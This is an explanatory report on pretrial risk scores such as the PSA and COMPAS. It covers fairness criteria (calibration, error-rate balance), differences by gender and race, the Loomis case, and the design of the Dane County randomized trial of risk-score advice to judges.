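# Risk-score advice to judges: how its effects differ by gender and race, and how to measure whether it is fair

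## How risk scores reach judges, and how advice can affect groups differently

A pretrial risk score is a number, computed from an arrested person's record, that ranks how likely they are to miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. In many US courts, the judge sees the score at the first hearing after the arrest, usually with a recommendation, and may ignore both. Supporters hope this advice makes decisions more consistent and keeps fewer low-risk people in jail. Critics fear that a score based on criminal records brings racial disparities in policing into judges' decisions. Both claims are about how showing judges the scores affects whole groups, such as women or Black defendants. Such claims need care because advice can help every group and still widen the gap between them.

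### The first appearance hearing

Most of this takes place at the first appearance, a hearing usually held within a day or two of the arrest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical hearing, in which the judge decides whether to release the person until the case ends and on what conditions. Almost everywhere, the judge may release the person on nothing more than a promise to return. The person has not been found guilty, so there is wide agreement that jail at this stage needs a good reason, usually the risk of a missed court date or a new crime. States weigh these risks differently. Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both along with other factors, while the New York statute that Imai and colleagues cite covers only missed court dates.

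The closest view of such hearings comes from Dane County, Wisconsin (which includes Madison), where researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomized trial and sat in on several sessions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes a judicial officer, called a commissioner, who heard the cases of 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, at three to seven minutes each, in a secure courtroom attached to the jail. The arrested person stood there but seldom spoke. One prosecutor and one public defender handled nearly all of the day's cases. The prosecutor talked mostly about the charges and criminal history, while the defender also talked about the person's home, family and work in the county. The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident on a screen.

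Judges mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail. A person given a signature bond paid nothing upfront and signed a promise to return. If they broke it, the county could claim a stated sum, but rarely did. Cash bail required the person to deposit money with the court before being released. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry to lend the money, and the procedure for holding someone without bail was so burdensome that the researchers found no record of its use. A high cash amount was therefore the practical way to keep someone in jail.

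Wisconsin law at the time required the commissioner to consider the gravity of the charges, past convictions, whether the person was already on bail, probation or parole, and any earlier breach of release conditions. But bail could be no higher than necessary to bring the person back to court. Danger to others could justify other conditions of release, but not higher bail. The Wisconsin Legislature (2023) has since loosened this limit for people accused of violent crimes, whose bail may now reflect the "totality of the circumstances", including the need to protect the public from serious harm.

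### From nine facts to a recommendation

The score in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation now called Arnold Ventures funded and any court can use for free. The PSA uses nine facts about the person's age, current case and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court (FTA), another from 1 to 6 for new criminal activity (NCA), and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal activity (NVCA). *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the initiative that promotes the tool, lists the factors, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives the points for each. Prior misdemeanors and prior felonies are separate factors but share a row in the table.

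| Factor | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 with both a misdemeanor and a felony | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 with three or more | 1, or 2 with three or more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 if more than once | 1, or 2 if more than once | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
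| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |

Software adds the points and converts the totals to scores. For FTA, 3 or 4 points make a score of 4, and 5 or 6 points make a score of 5. For NCA, 5 or 6 points make a score of 4, and 7 or 8 points make a score of 5. Four NVCA points raise the violence flag.

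A hypothetical 22-year-old is arrested for a nonviolent offense, with one other charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one court date missed last year. On the failure to appear (FTA) scale, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed court date 2. These 4 points convert to a score of 4. On the new criminal activity (NCA) scale, the pending charge adds 3 points, the conviction 1, the missed court date 1 and the defendant's age 2. These 7 points convert to a score of 5. A 23-year-old with the same record gets no NCA points for age, and so has 5 points and a score of 4.

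That one step matters in the next stage, where a local rule called the Decision Making Framework (DMF) converts the scores into a recommendation. Dane County's version, as Ben-Michael and colleagues describe it, recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise. It automatically recommended cash bail for certain serious violent charges, for people extradited from elsewhere and for anyone with the violence flag. So the recommendation is a signature bond for the 23-year-old and cash bail for the 22-year-old. Other places use different rules. The City of New Orleans published a matrix that maps the scores onto five risk levels, and the flag only moves a person up by one level.

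A high score is also a weaker prediction than it sounds. Stanford Law School (2019) lists the rates of new criminal activity in the data behind the original scale: 10% at a score of 1, 30% at 4, 48% at 5 and 55% at 6. This means 45% of people with the highest score, 6, had no new criminal activity on record.

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of the Dane County cases, told Greiner and colleagues that he began with the FTA score and the missed court dates behind it, then checked for a pending case, then looked at the new-crime (NCA) score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he found too coarse, and less to the DMF than to the scores, because he doubted that it was based on evidence. This order fits the law at the time, when only the risk of a missed court date could justify a larger sum. The DMF fits that law less well, because an NCA score of 5 was enough by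 itself to trigger a cash recommendation. The advice tested in the trial was the whole printout, which also included a criminal history that was sometimes more complete than the prosecutor's own search. Part of any effect may therefore come from the history rather than the score.

The PSA is now common. By 2026, APPR's *Implementing the PSA* listed four entire states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, including Los Angeles County and the counties around Chicago and Houston. By the list's population figures, about 94 million people live in these places, more than a quarter of the country. WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) cites an estimate that about 20% of Americans lived in places that used any validated pretrial tool in 2017. The 2026 list comes from the tool's promoter and doesn't show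 how often judges follow the advice, but it also leaves out courts that use other tools, such as COMPAS or Virginia's.

### One defendant and the outcomes nobody sees

Eddie Armstrong came before a Dane County commissioner in May 2018 after 11 days in jail, with three misdemeanor cases pending and a missed court date behind him. His scores, WisContext reported, were 4 for missed court and 3 for new crime, with no violence flag, and the recommendation was a signature bond. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, which his lawyer thought he was unlikely to raise. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation. Two months later Armstrong came to court with no new crimes on his record. In October he missed a morning hearing that he believed was in the afternoon, arrived later that day, and the court cancelled its planned warrant. (Greiner and colleagues count a missed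 date as a failure to appear only if it led to a warrant, so on their definition this one would not count.)

Judging whether the signature bond was the right decision requires knowing what Armstrong would have done under cash bail. The risk of losing $300 might have brought him to court in the morning. Or he might have been unable to pay, and missed no hearings because he was in jail. Statisticians call what he would do under each decision his potential outcomes. The effect of the decision on him is the difference between the two outcomes, but the record can contain only one of them.

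The same reasoning applies one step earlier, to the commissioner's decision. He would order one bond with the printout in front of him and perhaps a different one without it. His remark hints that the two differed for Armstrong, but a single case can't establish that. A trial that provides the printout in randomly chosen cases can estimate the average difference across many cases, because the hearings with and without it involve similar people.

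Even when the printout is randomly assigned, the judge still chooses whom to release, so evaluators can observe conduct after release only for the people the judge released. This is called the selective labels problem. If Armstrong had stayed in jail, for example, nobody would have learned whether he would have come to court from home. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to the data, which come from the same decision system that evaluators hope to improve. The PSA was also built from such data. According to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, the PSA's developers collected 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the others the person had stayed in jail or the records were incomplete.

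The problem can badly distort a comparison between groups. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men come before a judge, and that 20 in each group would be arrested again if released. The judge jails 10 women, 5 of whom would have been arrested again, and 40 men, 14 of whom would have been. Of the 90 women released, 15 (17%) are arrested again, compared with 6 (10%) of the 60 men released. Someone who saw only the court records would conclude that the men were safer to release, even though the same share of each group would have been arrested again if everyone had been released.

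### Three questions about fairness

People who ask whether a risk score is "fair" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether the score itself treats groups fairly. Researchers can study this by comparing scores with later conduct, without examining judges' decisions. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score, centered on two such tests. Calibration checks whether people with equal scores have the predicted outcome at equal rates in every group, and error-rate balance checks whether false alarms and misses are equally frequent across groups. The question arises for gender as well as race. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues built an experimental score from the records of more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. They found that women had substantially lower re-arrest rates than men with similar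 criminal histories, and they included gender in their formula so that it would not overstate women's risk. The PSA leaves gender out, so if the same pattern held elsewhere, a given PSA score would mean less risk for a woman than for a man.

Another question is whether judges respond to the same score in the same way whoever the defendant is. Even a perfectly calibrated score could do harm if judges gave a 5 more weight for one group than for another. The last question is whether seeing the advice widens or narrows the gap between groups in judges' decisions. Imai and colleagues observed that most of the debate after COMPAS concerned the properties of the scores, with far less work on how they affect judges' decisions.

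An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. In it, 80% of people in group A and 60% of people in group B have low scores. Without advice, the judge sets cash bail for 20% of people with low scores and 40% of people with high scores. With advice, those rates become 10% and 50%. Both with and without advice, the judge treats people with the same score alike, whichever group they belong to.

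| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail without advice | 24% | 28% | 4 points |
| Cash bail with advice | 18% | 26% | 8 points |
| Effect of the advice | −6 points | −2 points | +4 points |

For group A, the rate without advice is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%, and the other cells are calculated the same way. With advice, both groups face less cash bail, but the gap between them doubles. As the bottom row shows, the change in the gap always equals the effect in one group minus the effect in the other. With these numbers, advice reduces cash bail for a group only if more than half its members have low scores. If 40% did, the same judge with the same advice would set cash bail for 34% of the group instead of 32%.

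Whether this judge has become fairer depends on the goal. Someone who wants fewer people in group B to have to find bail money should welcome the advice, but someone who wants equality between the groups has reason to object. Showing that the score is calibrated, or that the judge treats the two groups alike at each score, does not settle the matter. The averages also hide that people with high scores in both groups now face cash bail more often. These people make up 40% of group B and 20% of group A.

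### Three routes to a different effect

In the example, the whole difference comes from the mix of scores, and real groups do differ in this way. The score that Picard and colleagues built ranked people about equally well within each racial group, but it put 37% of Black defendants in the high-risk categories, compared with 29% of Hispanic and 18% of white defendants. No New York court used it for decisions. A judge who used such a score to jail everyone in those categories and no one else would jail Black defendants at about twice the white rate without considering race.

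Judges may also respond differently to the same score for different groups, even without prejudice. If a judge already gives signature bonds to 95% of women with low scores, advice can spare at most another 5% of them from cash bail. It could spare a larger share of men with the same scores if fewer of them already get signature bonds. Judges also hear things that the score leaves out, such as the police account or the defendant's job. MDRC's *Pretrial Justice Collaborative Descriptive & Racial Disparity Analysis* (2023) covers some 5,300 Dane County cases in which judges had the printout. Judges followed the DMF less often for Black defendants than for others, and more often chose something milder than it recommended. This may reflect leniency towards Black defendants, or it may only mean that the DMF recommended harsher conditions for them, so that judges had more opportunity to choose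 something milder. The analysis does not measure the effect of the advice, because it includes no hearings without the printout.

Finally, the same decision can have different consequences. Someone who can't pay $300 bail may spend weeks in jail, while someone who can is released. PBS Wisconsin's *What Effects Do Pretrial Risk Assessments Have On Racial Biases* (2019) cites a 2007 study in which Black and Latino defendants were less than half as likely as white defendants to be able to afford the same bail. Suppose advice moves 10 people in each of two groups from cash bail to a signature bond, and that 3 people in one group and 6 in the other could not have paid the cash bail. The effect on bail decisions is identical, but the advice keeps twice as many people out of jail in the poorer group. When advice raises bail, as it does for high scores, the poorer group is harmed more.

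## The COMPAS dispute: fairness criteria for the score itself

A researcher can test whether a risk score treats groups fairly with little more than a list of scores and a record of later arrests. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica assembled both for COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to courts, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe used the same data to argue that it was not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of the dispute that "Both were right". The two sides had applied different tests, and an imperfect score could hardly have passed both.

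### What ProPublica counted

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had tried with a friend to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter. She had four juvenile misdemeanors on her record, and COMPAS gave her a score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

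Two cases picked for their contrast prove little, so ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores with reoffending across a larger group. The journalists obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale and used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and kept 7,214 people for the main comparison. Reoffending meant a new offense within two years that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. COMPAS calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk".

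COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had labeled low risk, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The disparity in false positives remained when ProPublica raised the cutoff from 5, which some critics thought too low, to 8 out of 10. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

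Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a flaw in the data that nobody in the original dispute had noticed. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years, unless they had reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. The table shows the results before and after he removed them. Percentages he does not print are calculated from his counts.

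| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,139 | 2,132 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| Labeled higher risk | 59% | 35% | 57% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Reoffended, among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
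| Reoffended, among those labeled low risk | 35% | 29% | 27% | 22% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The correction cannot change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The extra reoffenders also had much the same scores as the others.

Northpointe based its reply on the last two rows. It compared how often people with the same label reoffended, whereas ProPublica had compared how COMPAS labeled people with the same outcome. Among those labeled higher risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the label meant about the same for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes the company's claim that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". The small difference counts against the charge of bias, since Black defendants with the label reoffended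 slightly more often.

### The criteria as formulas

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the rival criteria as equations. Let Y be 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who does not, let S be the score, and let c be the cutoff above which the label is "high risk" (4 in ProPublica's analysis). For groups A and B:

- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s. People with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups.
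- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | S > c, A) = P(Y = 1 | S > c, B). This is the same idea applied to the high-risk label, and it is the test that Northpointe used.
- Error-rate balance: P(S > c | Y = 0, A) = P(S > c | Y = 0, B), and P(S ≤ c | Y = 1, A) = P(S ≤ c | Y = 1, B). False positives and false negatives are equally frequent in both groups.
- Equal selection rates, or statistical parity: P(S > c | A) = P(S > c | B). The same share of each group gets the label.

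In Chouldechova's tests, COMPAS was roughly calibrated with respect to race and met predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or more, but failed error-rate balance at every cutoff. It also fell far short of equal selection rates, a criterion Chouldechova set aside as hard to justify for predicting crime. However, *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) used the same counts to make a related criticism. COMPAS labeled 59% of Black defendants higher risk, while 51% of Black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%.

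An invented score with two values, high and low, shows why calibration and error-rate balance conflict. In both groups, 60% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores reoffend, so the score is calibrated. The groups differ only in the share of people who have high scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score: reoffend / do not | 30 / 20 | 15 / 10 |
| Low score: reoffend / do not | 10 / 40 | 15 / 60 |
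| Base rate (share who reoffend) | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 = 33% | 10 of 70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 = 25% | 15 of 30 = 50% |

This is the pattern ProPublica found, and it arises even though a score means the same thing in both groups. Half of group A has a high score, and because the score is imperfect, many of these people will not reoffend. Group B has fewer high scores and therefore fewer false alarms, but a larger share of its reoffenders get low scores. If a designer made group A's error rates match group B's, the label would correctly flag 20 of A's 40 reoffenders and wrongly flag 14% of the other 60, or between 8 and 9 people. A high score would then mean a 70% chance of reoffending in group A but 60% in group B, so the score would no longer be calibrated.

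Chouldechova's general proof is a single equation. With p for the base rate, PPV for the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a perfect predictor, where both rates are zero. In ProPublica's original counts, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the Black false positive rate would therefore still have been 1.6 times the white one, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9.

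A score with more than two values can sometimes be calibrated while the high-risk label based on it has equal error rates across groups. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reworked the Broward scores to achieve this for Black and white defendants. The result is consistent with Chouldechova's equation because, with unequal base rates and equal error rates, the label must mean a different chance of reoffending in each group, even though each score means the same chance in both. A judge who saw the label without the score would therefore be misled.

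### Which criterion matters

When the criteria conflict, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) would give up error-rate balance. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, they argue that a judge should detain people whose risk exceeds the harm of a detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the cutoff is 50%. A judge who applies the same cutoff to everyone treats equally risky people equally, but the error rates will differ whenever one group has more people above the cutoff. To equalize the error rates, the judge would need a separate cutoff for each group, and would jail some people while releasing riskier people from the other group.

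Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, make the same point with diabetes screening, which benefits patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. At that cutoff, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Cutoffs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make the two rates equal. But then some white patients would get a test that isn't worth it for them, and some Asian patients who need it would not.

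The analogy is weaker for jail because screening is for the patient's own good, whereas detention burdens one person to protect others. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so detention largely benefits the defendant's own community. But a benefit to the community does little for a defendant who would not have reoffended, and the false positive rate is the measure that counts such defendants.

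Corbett-Davies and Goel also describe weaknesses in calibration. A bank that wanted to refuse loans to minority applicants could score people by neighborhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If residents of the same neighborhood defaulted at about the same rate regardless of race, the score would be calibrated, but the bank could still turn away creditworthy people in poor areas. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) provides a milder, real example from Broward County. Jabri modeled COMPAS scores with and without data on where defendants lived. Neighborhood data changed the share of correct predictions of reoffending by less than 0.05 percentage points, but accounted for 19% to 24% of the gap between Black and white defendants' scores. A designer could therefore choose between two scores with nearly equal accuracy but very different racial gaps, and calibration would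 not help with the choice. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen objects to calibration as the sole test for a different reason. Nobody treats a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, he argues, and he sees no good reason to treat algorithms differently.

Both criteria also rely on arrests as a stand-in for crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offenses, especially minor ones such as drug use. Suppose that in each of two groups, 20% of the people with a certain score are arrested again, but police catch two thirds of offenders in the first group and half in the second. Then 30% of the first group and 40% of the second actually offended. The score is calibrated for arrests, but it overstates the first group's risk of offending relative to the second's. Arrest records alone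 cannot reveal this, so Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting violent crime, for which researchers believe arrests are less skewed.

### Women and men with the same COMPAS score

In the same Broward data, COMPAS was roughly calibrated for race but not for gender. Women made up 1,395 of ProPublica's 7,214 defendants. By ProPublica's estimate, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared the sexes score by score and found that less than half of women with a 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with a 7. Across the scale, women were about as likely to reoffend as men who scored two points lower. Barenstein's correction lowers all these rates but leaves the pattern in place. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) found a matching pattern in the errors, which fell mainly on women with high scores and men with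 low ones.

Part of the reason is that women reoffend less than men with similar records, as Picard and colleagues also found in New York. But COMPAS also gave women higher scores than similar men. In ProPublica's regression, women were 19% more likely than men to score above "low" after adjustment for age, race, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) put women's average score at 4.05 and estimated that men with the same characteristics would have averaged 3.60. COMPAS also uses a long questionnaire about things like family, housing and work, and some answers may raise women's scores without indicating as much risk. This is a guess, because neither analysis included the questionnaire answers. The difference was reversed on the separate score for violent crime, where women had about half of men's odds of a medium or high score.

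Some of the literature is unclear about whether COMPAS is calibrated for gender. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites one source for the claim that it is, and another for the finding that it "systematically overclassif[ies] women in high risk groupings". Both could be true if they concern different versions of COMPAS or different places. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

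A judge in Broward who jailed everyone with a score of 6 or more would have jailed women with a 7 while releasing men with a 5 who were just as likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a court which took gender into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. They add that some judges already mentally discount women's scores. Scoring women and men separately would make that adjustment consistent.

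The argument against using gender in the score is partly legal. American courts demand a strong justification for any government decision that explicitly depends on sex or race. A man with the same record as a woman would also get a higher score because of how other men behave. And the accuracy argument for using gender applies to race too. ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants in every COMPAS risk category, so scoring by race would have raised Black defendants' scores. Jabri quotes the legal scholar Sonja Starr on "a general consensus that using race would be unconstitutional". Someone who accepts gender and rejects race therefore needs a reason beyond accuracy. Skewed arrest data could be one, if policing distorts the comparison between races more than the one between sexes, but the Broward data aren't enough to tell whether it does.

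### What the court said in Loomis

Wisconsin used a version of COMPAS that took gender into account, and a man named Eric Loomis objected. He asked for a new sentencing hearing after a La Crosse County judge considered his COMPAS report. His lawyer's brief, Rosenberg (2015), argued that relying on COMPAS had denied him due process, listing gender first among its reasons. In a question quoted in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the appeals court asked a higher court whether using COMPAS violated due process "because COMPAS assessments take gender into account" or because its secret formula kept defendants from challenging its validity.

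In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled unanimously against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), as MPR News reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). Both sides had agreed that men reoffend more often on average, and the court reasoned from this that including gender makes the score more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel quote a passage in which the court wrote that a factor that promotes accuracy "serves the interests of institutions and defendants, rather than a discriminatory purpose". The court also held that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his gender, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's summary, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

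The ruling is narrow. Loomis argued from due process, so the court did not decide whether separate scoring violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which is the more natural ground for a complaint about sex discrimination. The case also concerned sentencing. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the logic carries over to pretrial release, but the court had no reason to address that question. The court also required every COMPAS report given to a sentencing judge to carry written warnings, including that the formula is a trade secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.

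### Testing the PSA in six groups

The PSA, the score used in the Dane County trial, is public, which answers the complaint about secrecy. It uses neither race nor gender, but a given score could still mean something different for a Black woman than for a white man. *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex* (DeMichele, Silver and colleagues) examines this using 26,336 people whom three counties in two states booked and released in 2017 and 2018. The counties did not yet use the PSA, so the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from the records. Arnold Ventures, which backs the PSA, funded the study, but the researchers had no part in developing the tool.

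They first looked at how well the scores rank people. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table lists the number of people in each group, with the AUC for new arrests in brackets.

| | County 1 | County 2 | County 3 |
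|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2,249 (0.68) | 1,905 (0.60) | 1,573 (0.68) |
| White women | 920 (0.66) | 818 (0.60) | 689 (0.63) |
| Black men | 12,393 (0.63) | 717 (0.60) | 226 (0.70) |
| Black women | 4,384 (0.65) | 197 (0.66) | 61 (0.83) |
| Hispanic men | – | – | 165 (0.68) |
| Hispanic women | – | – | 39 (0.79) |

DeMichele and colleagues found one significant difference between groups across all three PSA scales. In County 1, the score for missed court dates ranked white women by risk more accurately (0.69) than it ranked Black men (0.60). In County 2, the same score did no better than chance for white women.

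A score can rank women and men equally well and still overstate every woman's risk, so equal ranking does not establish calibration. The researchers also tested whether the link between score and outcome differed between white men and other groups. One of the 32 comparisons met their strict threshold (p < 0.001). In County 1, each extra point on the new-crime scale raised the odds of a new arrest by 73% for white men but only about 42% for Black men. By the model's estimates, Black men with scores above 3 had a lower risk of arrest than white men with the same score, and at a score of 5 their odds were about a third lower. Under a rule like Dane County's, a score of 5 is enough to trigger a cash bail recommendation. This difference matters because it comes from the county with three quarters of the people in the study and affects high scores, where the score does the most harm. DeMichele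 and colleagues treat it as an isolated exception in results that support the PSA.

The strict threshold guards against chance findings in so many tests, but it also makes real differences easier to miss. At the usual threshold of 0.05, four of the 32 comparisons would be significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. Two of the four concern white women, for whom the missed-court score was less informative than for white men. Every comparison is with white men, so the study never tests Black women against Black men. Its estimates for County 1 imply that Black women had about 23% lower odds of a new arrest than Black men with the same score. If 28% of the men were arrested, about 23% of the women would be. This is the same kind of overstatement of women's risk as in COMPAS, but smaller. White women in County 1 differed little from white men on new arrests, but had about 40% lower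 odds of a violent one at the same violence score, though that estimate is very uncertain. The County 3 data include only 61 Black women, none of whom was arrested for a violent crime, so no test could show much about them.

Research in Kentucky has found broadly similar results. DeMichele and colleagues summarize an earlier study there, which found both crime scales equally predictive and calibrated for Black and white defendants, while the missed-court scale predicted better for white defendants. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) judged the groups close enough to call the raw violence score calibrated, but noted that at equal scores, Black defendants were consistently arrested somewhat more often than white defendants, and men more often than women.

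None of these tests can answer the critics' deeper objection, described in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021), that risk tools learn from the records of unequal policing and make the result look objective. This objection persuaded the Pretrial Justice Institute, once a prominent supporter of risk scores, to turn against them. A test that uses new arrests as its outcome treats the disputed records as accurate. Selection was also unequal in the County 1 data, where Black men averaged 2.7 on the new-crime scale and white men 2.1. Among the Black men, 28% were arrested again, compared with 21% of the white men. With base rates that far apart, Chouldechova's equation means that a label with equal predictive value for both groups could not also have equal error rates. DeMichele and colleagues do not report the error rates.

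### From the score to the decision

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates would affect defendants if everyone labeled high risk received a fixed extra penalty. The average difference in penalty between groups is that extra penalty multiplied by the difference in error rates. If the higher-risk label in Broward had always added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend.

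But the calculation assumes that the label decides the case. Barenstein cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill which found that COMPAS did influence bail in Broward, with decisions shifting at the boundaries between risk classes, but this doesn't mean judges always followed it. If a judge ignored COMPAS, its error rates would not have affected defendants, while a judge who followed it selectively could have made a balanced score unfair. Suppose a score wrongly flags 20 of every 100 harmless people in each of two groups, and the judge jails 15 of the 20 in one group and 5 in the other. The score's error rates are balanced, but harmless people in the first group are three times as likely to go to jail. To detect this, researchers must look at the decisions themselves. They can count the judge's errors in each group or use principal fairness, which compares people who would respond in the same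 way to each possible decision.

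## The Dane County trial: design and effects on decisions and outcomes

As far as Imai and colleagues know, the Dane County trial was the first real-world randomized test of an algorithmic risk score in criminal court. Racial disparity was part of the reason for the trial. Local campaigners cited figures showing that Black people made up 48% of those incarcerated in the county but only 5% to 6% of its residents. County officials wanted a validated risk tool, but their chair described them as "mindful of the potential for mixed – and sometimes inequitable – results" in a press release, *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (Dane County Community Justice Council, 2024). They therefore adopted the PSA and its local recommendation rule, the DMF, and let Harvard's Access to Justice Lab test them. The advice changed decisions modestly, but the researchers found no significant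 change in crime, missed court dates, time in jail or racial fairness.

### Even and odd case numbers

A court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Other court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible person, usually 15 to 30 a day. If the case number was even, they printed the scores, the DMF recommendation and the criminal history used to produce them, and handed copies to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender. If the number was odd, the software blocked printing. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't influence which group a case went into. Everyone in the courtroom could see the number, which made a missing printout easy to notice.

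Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually read the printout together with the police affidavit, and often asked the lawyers why their recommendations differed from the printout's. In odd-numbered cases, he still had the affidavit, the lawyers' arguments and the state's court database. The trial therefore measures what the printout added to that information.

Cases entered the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first year had only about 2,200 eligible hearings, rather than the 3,000 to 3,400 expected from earlier records, so the county extended the trial by six months. The plan was to follow each case for two years and record missed court dates, new arrests and days in jail.

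### What the comparison isolates

Whether a case number is even has nothing to do with the defendant, so the two groups should be alike apart from the printout, even in ways that nobody recorded. In the first year's 2,262 hearings, women made up 21.4% of the group with the printout and 20.9% of the group without it. Black defendants made up 43.9% and 44.8% respectively, and the average new-crime (NCA) scores were 3.59 and 3.56. If the commissioner's decisions differed between the groups by more than chance would explain, the printout must have been the cause.

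Comparing even and odd case numbers gives much stronger evidence about the PSA than comparing the years before and after the county introduced it, because other reforms might have reduced jail stays without any risk score. In July 2016 the county cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. During the trial it also stopped requiring drug tests of everyone on release and began sending text reminders of court dates. These reforms applied to even and odd case numbers alike, so they can't explain a difference between the two groups.

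The trial did not completely separate hearings with advice from hearings without it. Commissioner Jason Hanson, who heard cases in both groups, said he got better with experience at guessing the scores in odd-numbered cases. Someone arrested twice could also have an even-numbered case followed by an odd-numbered one, and the commissioner might remember the earlier printout. Both problems make the groups more alike, so introducing the PSA to a court that had never seen it might have a larger effect than the trial measured. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate courts with several judges and to examine how the method of assigning cases can bias estimates of the advice's effect.

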